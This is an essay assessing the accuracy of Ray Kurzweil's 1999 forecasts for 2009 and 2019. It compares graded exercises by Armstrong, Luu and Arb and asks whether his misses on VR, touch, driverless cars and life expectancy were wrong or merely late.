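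Assessors may also have got their facts wrong. One commenter pointed out that people tend not to know about the newest products, which would push their grades towards false. This nearly happened in the pilot, where the strict commenter was about to fail a prediction until he learned from Armstrong's link that the systems existed. Outsiders can't check for such mistakes in the full exercise, because only about a quarter of the assessments came with comments or reasons, and Armstrong didn't publish those. But the mistakes would have to be very common for Kurzweil's own score of 86% to be right. Every "cannot decide" and "weakly false" would have to become a hit, along with about 100 of the 172 grades of "false".

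Many of the statements also tend to be right or wrong together. For example, predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software that needs fast hardware can all follow from the expectation that chips will improve, so whether chips do improve will largely determine whether all three come true. The 172 statements therefore provide far fewer than 172 independent tests of Kurzweil's foresight.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but when a commenter asked how he had calculated the chance rate, he said it was a subjective impression and there was no decent way to establish one. Judging afterwards which predictions were easy is unreliable. Commenters argued at length, for instance, over whether China's growth had been obvious in 1999. Some cited its momentum, and others replied that people had once said the same of Japan. The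 most promising suggestion came from a reader who, as a high-school student, had marked in the margins of the book which predictions he agreed with. His notes would have provided a baseline, though only from one person.

### The 2014 paper

In the journal version of the exercise, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) called 42% "impressive" because many of the predictions were specific. Some failed because they were specific, such as the forecast about harvesting idle computers on the internet. The researchers were much less impressed by Kurzweil's self-assessment, and inferred from it that he "does not make good use of feedback".

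Armstrong and colleagues concluded that readers should trust Kurzweil's model, by which they meant only the exponential growth of computing, more than his judgment. They tested it by asking whether the trend would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. The law of accelerating returns fails this test when Kurzweil applies it to the whole of evolution, since a meteor impact could have set life back by millions of years. It does better for computers, because the researchers found it hard to imagine a technological civilization lasting through the past fifty years without rapid exponential growth in computing.

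They also took the 42% as validating the model, which is harder to accept. Hardly any of the statements are about computer speed, and many of the true ones, such as those on portable computers and distance learning, didn't need speed to double every twelve months. The grades are better evidence of how well Kurzweil guessed what people would do with computers.

### Why Luu got 7%

In 2022 Luu graded a different set of predictions. He used the version of Wikipedia's bulleted list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited in support of the 86% figure. Luu could rate 59 entries and marked four correct, or 7%. Adding three doubtful entries and counting them as correct raises this to 7 of 62, or 11%.

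More than half of the list is about 2019, and some of it comes from Kurzweil's earlier writing, including a voice-activated typewriter predicted for 1985, so the 7% isn't a score for the 2009 chapter. The entries are also summaries by Wikipedia's editors. The list gives the roads prediction as a single item, without the second sentence about local roads that could have earned a point.

Luu graded these summaries strictly. If an entry joined several claims with "and", all of them had to be true. He failed the prediction that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, because only book-sized computers were in use. He accepted that people could give their computers spoken commands in 2009, but thought this prediction failed in spirit because the software worked so poorly.

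Luu also rejected the defense that a low score is respectable when the predictions are bold. He argued that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as the forecast that the world economy would not collapse. If the bold predictions all fail, their boldness shouldn't earn extra credit for the safe ones. That rule is reasonable, but Luu didn't sort the whole list into bold and safe predictions.

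Luu's strictness lowers Kurzweil's score even with Armstrong's data. Luu counts anything short of "true" as a miss, and by that standard the nine assessors gave Kurzweil 27%.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The research group Arb later scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the work because people often dismissed AI forecasts by saying that nobody predicts the distant future well. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) explains that he chose the three because they were famous for their stories, so their fame didn't depend on having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and ignored the fiction.

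Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. The table covers predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Its hit rates leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Hit rate, difficult predictions |
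|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Leaving out the "cannot decide" grades in the same way gives Kurzweil 48% for 2009, slightly above Clarke. But Kurzweil was predicting ten years ahead, which should be much easier. On the other hand, his predictions could also be wrong about the date, while most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb had to fill in a typical one.

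Arb's grades also depend on the grader. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and score the predictions in an Asimov newspaper article, using nearly the same scoring rules as Arb. The model found ten of the predictions Arb had found and gave seven of them the same score. It generally graded more harshly than Arb, and it seems to have merged some statements Arb had counted separately.

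Karnofsky thinks hit rates of 40–50% are normal for interesting predictions about the future. He cites *The Year 2000*, a famous set of professional forecasts from the 1960s by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A 2002 study judged about 45% of those forecasts accurate. Karnofsky rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", taking into account the much worse grades for 2019. Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up and argues that near misses should count as misses. Counting all of Arb's middle category as misses lowers Asimov's hit rate to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%.

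The difficulty ratings are more informative than the totals. Heinlein was right about only one of 17 difficult predictions, and some of his correct predictions were easy ones, such as that there would be no time travel. Asimov did about as well on the difficult predictions as on the rest. Armstrong's assessors didn't rate difficulty, so we can't tell from their 42% whether Kurzweil's record is more like Heinlein's or Asimov's.

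## What did he predict for 2019, and were the misses wrong or only late?

Kurzweil's chapter on 2009 mostly extends products that people could already buy in 1999, such as laptops and dictation software. His chapter on 2019 is much bolder, predicting that paper will have nearly disappeared and that people will do much of their talking, learning and lovemaking in virtual reality.

### Life in Kurzweil's 2019

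Kurzweil wrote of 2019, "People routinely use three-dimensional displays built into their glasses, or contact lenses." The displays would project images onto the retina at a higher resolution than human vision and lay a virtual scene over the real one. Phone calls would include three-dimensional images so lifelike that "a person can be fooled" into thinking the other person is physically there.

He made an equally strong claim about touch: "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing." It would simulate pressure, temperature, texture and moistness, though the user would have to enter a booth to feel them. People would use it for medical examinations and sex, and many would prefer it "even when a human partner is nearby".

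Kurzweil also predicted that software would take on social roles. In his 2019, simulated teachers do most of the teaching, and "the vast majority of transactions include a simulated person". He was more cautious about love and friendship, writing that people were "beginning to have relationships with automated personalities" as teachers, caretakers, companions and lovers.

For 2019, Kurzweil predicted automated driving systems "in most roads" in the Time Line and "in nearly all roads" in the chapter. He also predicted that the expected life span would have risen "to over one hundred". Molly, his imagined reader, always knows where her children are because they have eaten a paste containing millions of tiny computers. *How Futurists Got The Future All Wrong*, a blog post on indi.ca, points out that parents can track their children with GPS.

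Kurzweil was gloomier about society. He predicted that the underclass would still exist in 2019 and that privacy would still be a political issue, with "practically every move stored in a database somewhere".

Admirers often leave out the details that make these predictions bold. In a 2024 forum thread, Varyk credited Kurzweil with foreseeing computers built into eyeglasses, because Google Glass existed. Blakestacey replied with passages from the book in which such displays are the main way people communicate, which Google Glass never came close to being.

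### The Turing test sentence

Critics misquote him too. Kurzweil wrote that in 2019 "There are widespread reports of computers passing the Turing Test", but that the tests "do not meet the criteria established by knowledgeable observers". He expected a computer to pass properly in 2029. AGIRecord's *Ray Kurzweil*, an entry in an online collection of failed AI predictions, attributes nearly the opposite prediction for 2019 to him, "Computers routinely pass the Turing Test", and counts it as a miss.

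Something very like this happened in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. People around the world congratulated Kurzweil on winning his bet with Mitch Kapor, but in *My view on the chatbot claiming to pass the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2014) did not accept that he had won. The chatbot posed as a 13-year-old boy writing in his second language, and its conversations with the judges reportedly lasted only five minutes. Kurzweil asked it how many marbles would be in a bowl if it held two and he added two more. It answered "Not too many" and said it had forgotten the number.

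One famous episode may not amount to "widespread reports", but the prediction deserves at least a "weakly true". It is also the only one of eleven predictions that indi.ca marks right, though for the wrong reason. The post argues that ChatGPT could pass the Turing test by 2023, but Kurzweil had predicted claims of passing that experts would reject.

### Thirty-four assessors and 105 statements

Armstrong called for volunteers again in April 2020 and published the results in May, in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020). He divided the chapter into 105 statements. Of the 46 people who signed up with a valid email address, 34 returned grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. The 34 made 3,078 assessments, about 29 per statement, compared with three per statement in his assessment of the 2009 predictions.

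The assessors used the same five-point scale and again worked through the statements in random order. Armstrong told them to judge whether each statement was true in 2019 and to ignore the pandemic. That instruction mattered because Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would happen remotely, which was false in 2019 but looked true by April 2020.

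Armstrong published the overall result as a chart. The 2019 percentages below are approximate because a commenter read them off that chart. Armstrong wrote that more than half of the grades were "false".

| Grade | 2009 statements | 2019 statements |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | 50% |

Having seen only the 2009 results, the same commenter had written down a guess that 35–45% of the 2019 predictions would be rated "false" and 15–20% "true". Both estimates were too favorable to Kurzweil.

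To measure agreement, Armstrong calculated the standard deviation of the grades for each statement. It is 0 if every assessor gives the same grade, about 1.4 if all five grades are equally common, and 2 if half the assessors answer 1 and half answer 5. The average across statements was 0.97, so the assessors agreed moderately well.

They unanimously marked five statements "false". Two were about lifelike three-dimensional calls, and three were about the touch booth itself, its popularity for medicine and sex, and people's preference for it over a partner who is nearby. These are hardly five independent errors, because the booth's popularity and people's preference for it both depend on the booth existing.

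One reader had warned that somebody would probably misremember the scale and use 5 for "true". Anyone who did so throughout would have broken the unanimity on these five statements, so at least the 24 people who graded everything can't have made that mistake throughout.

The statement with the best average grade, 1.3, was "The existence of the human underclass continues as an issue." Armstrong said it was less trivial than it looks, because many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, but it mostly predicts that an old problem will persist. The privacy statement came second, with 1.4, and is more impressive. It combines near-unbreakable encryption with databases that record almost everything people do, and by 2019 billions of people had both on their phones.

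Assessors disagreed most (standard deviation 1.7) about whether computation was so widespread that "a student's not having a computer is rarely an issue". The answer depends on which students are meant. More than 46% of assessors chose "cannot decide" for the statement that people now fully recognize the brain as having many specialized regions. One commenter objected that this was not a prediction, because anatomists had known it for centuries.

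### Did he really do worse than for 2009?

The share of predictions graded true or weakly true fell from 42% for 2009 to about 24% for 2019, but in 2020 Armstrong dropped the two-year grace period he had allowed for the 2009 predictions. He explained that a prediction of a pandemic "in 2018" should count as false or weakly false, while "around 2018" would be true or weakly true.

The grading instructions also changed, probably in Kurzweil's favor. Armstrong told the first group to be strict about ambiguous wording but told the second to use their intuition. The second group was also almost entirely different people, and nobody has checked how they would have graded the 2009 statements.

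The loss of the grace period can't have lowered Kurzweil's score much. By 2021 people still weren't wearing displays in their contact lenses or entering touch booths, and life expectancy was nowhere near one hundred. His predictions about remote teaching and meetings would have scored better, but only because of the pandemic. Video meeting software had been good enough for years, but most people had preferred to meet in person. So the 2019 predictions probably were less accurate than those for 2009, though the drop of 18 percentage points is only a rough measure of the difference.

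### Ten years late, or half speed?

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that his predictions were only late. Two versions came up in the discussion of the results. In one, every prediction comes true ten years late. In the other, change takes twice as long as Kurzweil expected, counting from 1999.

| | 2009 chapter comes true in | 2019 chapter comes true in | Late 2026 should look like his forecast for |
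|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years late | 2019 | 2029 | 2016 |
| Half speed | 2019 | 2039 | 2012 or 2013 |

Both versions give the same date for the 2009 chapter, so we can use it to judge whether either is plausible, but not which is better. The evidence is thin. Armstrong mentioned a suggestion that the 2009 predictions were mostly correct by 2019, and when a reader asked whether this was well established, he pointed to a thread on a futurology forum. The economist Arnold Kling reread the book about twenty years after Kurzweil wrote it. In *Reality vs. Kurzweil's expectations*, he also thought that most of the 2009 predictions had come true only after 2009, and could think of few things that had arrived early or turned out better than Kurzweil predicted.

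The commenter who proposed the half-speed version gave it only a 25% chance, and the ten-year version 15%. Armstrong expected no consistent delay, "just some predictions right, some premature, some wrong". He also noticed that most of the predictions would stay true once they came true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise over time even without a consistent delay, so a better score in 2029 wouldn't by itself show that he had been ten years early.

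A forecast is late if the thing Kurzweil described appears after the date he gave. Such a forecast was still wrong about the date, even if it is true now. If something else appears and does the same job, as GPS did for Molly's paste, he was right about the need but wrong about the technology.

### Translation and talking computers

The best example of a Kurzweil prediction that came true late is the translating telephone, which he expected by 2009. According to The Christian Science Monitor's 1999 review, the person at the other end would hear the translation "in your voice". Google released almost exactly this in August 2025 with its Pixel 10 phones, which translate calls while people talk, imitate the speaker's voice and support Japanese. Apple added live translation to iPhone calls a month later. Digital Watch's *Most transformative decade begins as Kurzweil’s AI vision unfolds* also lists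 machine translation and real-time voice synthesis among the technologies that have arrived.

That is sixteen years late for the full version, although apps that translated one speaker at a time were useful well before then. Kurzweil also said that people would "commonly" use such telephones. A feature that comes with a popular phone is much closer to that than the iPhone app he cited in 2010, but people who have the feature don't necessarily use it.

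For 2019, Kurzweil predicted that "most interaction with computing" would be through gestures and spoken conversation. Computers couldn't hold such conversations in 2019, but they can now. People still mostly tap and type, so the prediction remains false unless every swipe on a touchscreen counts as a gesture. The technology was a few years late, but he was wrong about how much people would want to talk to it.

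A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* thought this was part of a pattern in which Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology but generally made much better forecasts about software. The commenter's example was the prediction that neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used. Kurzweil was wrong about genetic algorithms, but the commenter thought people in 1999 would have dismissed the whole idea.

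### Companions

Kurzweil may have been on time about automated companions. He wrote only that people were "beginning" to have relationships with them, and some users of Replika, a companion app available since 2017, treated it as a friend or a romantic partner. indi.ca was therefore too harsh in claiming in 2023 that relationships with software weren't happening at all.

AI companions have since become common. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 72% of American teenagers had tried one and about half used one regularly. But the companions of 2019 were poor at conversation, and a strict assessor could reasonably say that Kurzweil meant something much more capable. On that reading he was three to five years early, which is less than either version of the delay would imply.

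### Driverless cars

By the end of 2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Baidu ran a similar service in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Someone who remembers only that Kurzweil predicted self-driving cars will think he was a few years early.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 automated driving systems would be installed in "nearly all roads". Driverless taxis still operate in only a limited number of cities, and people do almost all of the world's driving. That part of the prediction may only be late. But he was wrong about the technology, because driverless cars still rely on their own sensors rather than on equipment in the roads.

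Others shared Kurzweil's optimism about cars. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks began publishing his own dated predictions because he thought people were far too excited. For example, some feared that truck-driving jobs were about to vanish. Brooks (2020) explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that he had promised to review his predictions every January for 32 years.

### Virtual reality and touch

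Virtual reality is much further from Kurzweil's description. The closest product to his glasses in 2025 was Meta's Ray-Ban Display, which went on sale that September for $799. It shows messages, maps and captions on a small screen in one lens and doesn't surround the wearer with a virtual world. Headsets do, but indi.ca notes that Apple's Vision Pro weighs nearly a kilogram with its battery, which lasts about two hours, and that projected sales of the headset fell from a million to 150,000. Mojo Vision tested a prototype contact lens with a built-in display in 2022 and stopped work on it the next year.

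Touch is harder still, partly because it is several senses. Smithsonian Magazine's *Here's What the Future of Haptic Technology Looks (Or Rather, Feels) Like* explains that nerves in the skin register pressure, friction and temperature. Nerves in the muscles, tendons and joints also help us feel movement, position and force. Devices worn on the fingers usually target the nerves in the skin, while devices that the user grasps often target the deeper ones. A virtual brick that presses on the fingertips but weighs nothing doesn't feel like a brick. One researcher told the magazine that engineers would eventually have to recreate real-world physics, including weight, and called this "a really hard problem".

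According to Open!'s *Dreaming and Doing Haptics*, people use over four billion devices with simple touch feedback, which is mostly used for things like vibrating alerts. Kurzweil predicted that the technology would be fully convincing in 2019, but that year the chief technology officer of Immersion, a company that specializes in touch, described the field as still in its infancy.

Gloves, vests and bracelets can now imitate some pressure, texture and temperature. In *Haptics and multisensory interfaces*, GESDA, a science foundation in Geneva, forecasts that experiences identical to real ones are about 25 years away and will need a direct connection to the brain. If that is right, the touch environment Kurzweil predicted won't arrive by 2029 or 2039 either, though he may still be right that people will one day have it.

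### Life expectancy

Life expectancy is a better test than most of the gadgets of whether Kurzweil's predictions were wrong or only late, because governments measure it every year. In the United States it rose by 2.1 years, from 76.7 in 1999 to 78.8 in 2019. Kurzweil's prediction of one hundred required a rise of more than 23 years. At the actual pace, reaching it would take about two more centuries.

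American life expectancy was still only about 79 in 2024. It would have to rise by 21 years by 2029 for Kurzweil's prediction to come true ten years late, or by 2039 for it to come true at half the speed he predicted, which would take 1.4 years of gain per year. It has been rising by about a tenth of a year per year, with several falls, so it is not following a slower version of his trend.

Kurzweil still expects something like this acceleration. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he says that AI's effect on medicine will let people who look after their health reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, when medicine will add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy for every year they live. This may happen, but it would be a sharp break from the record since 1999. The new forecast also covers only "those who are diligent with their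 health", while the forecast for 2019 was about the expected life span in general.
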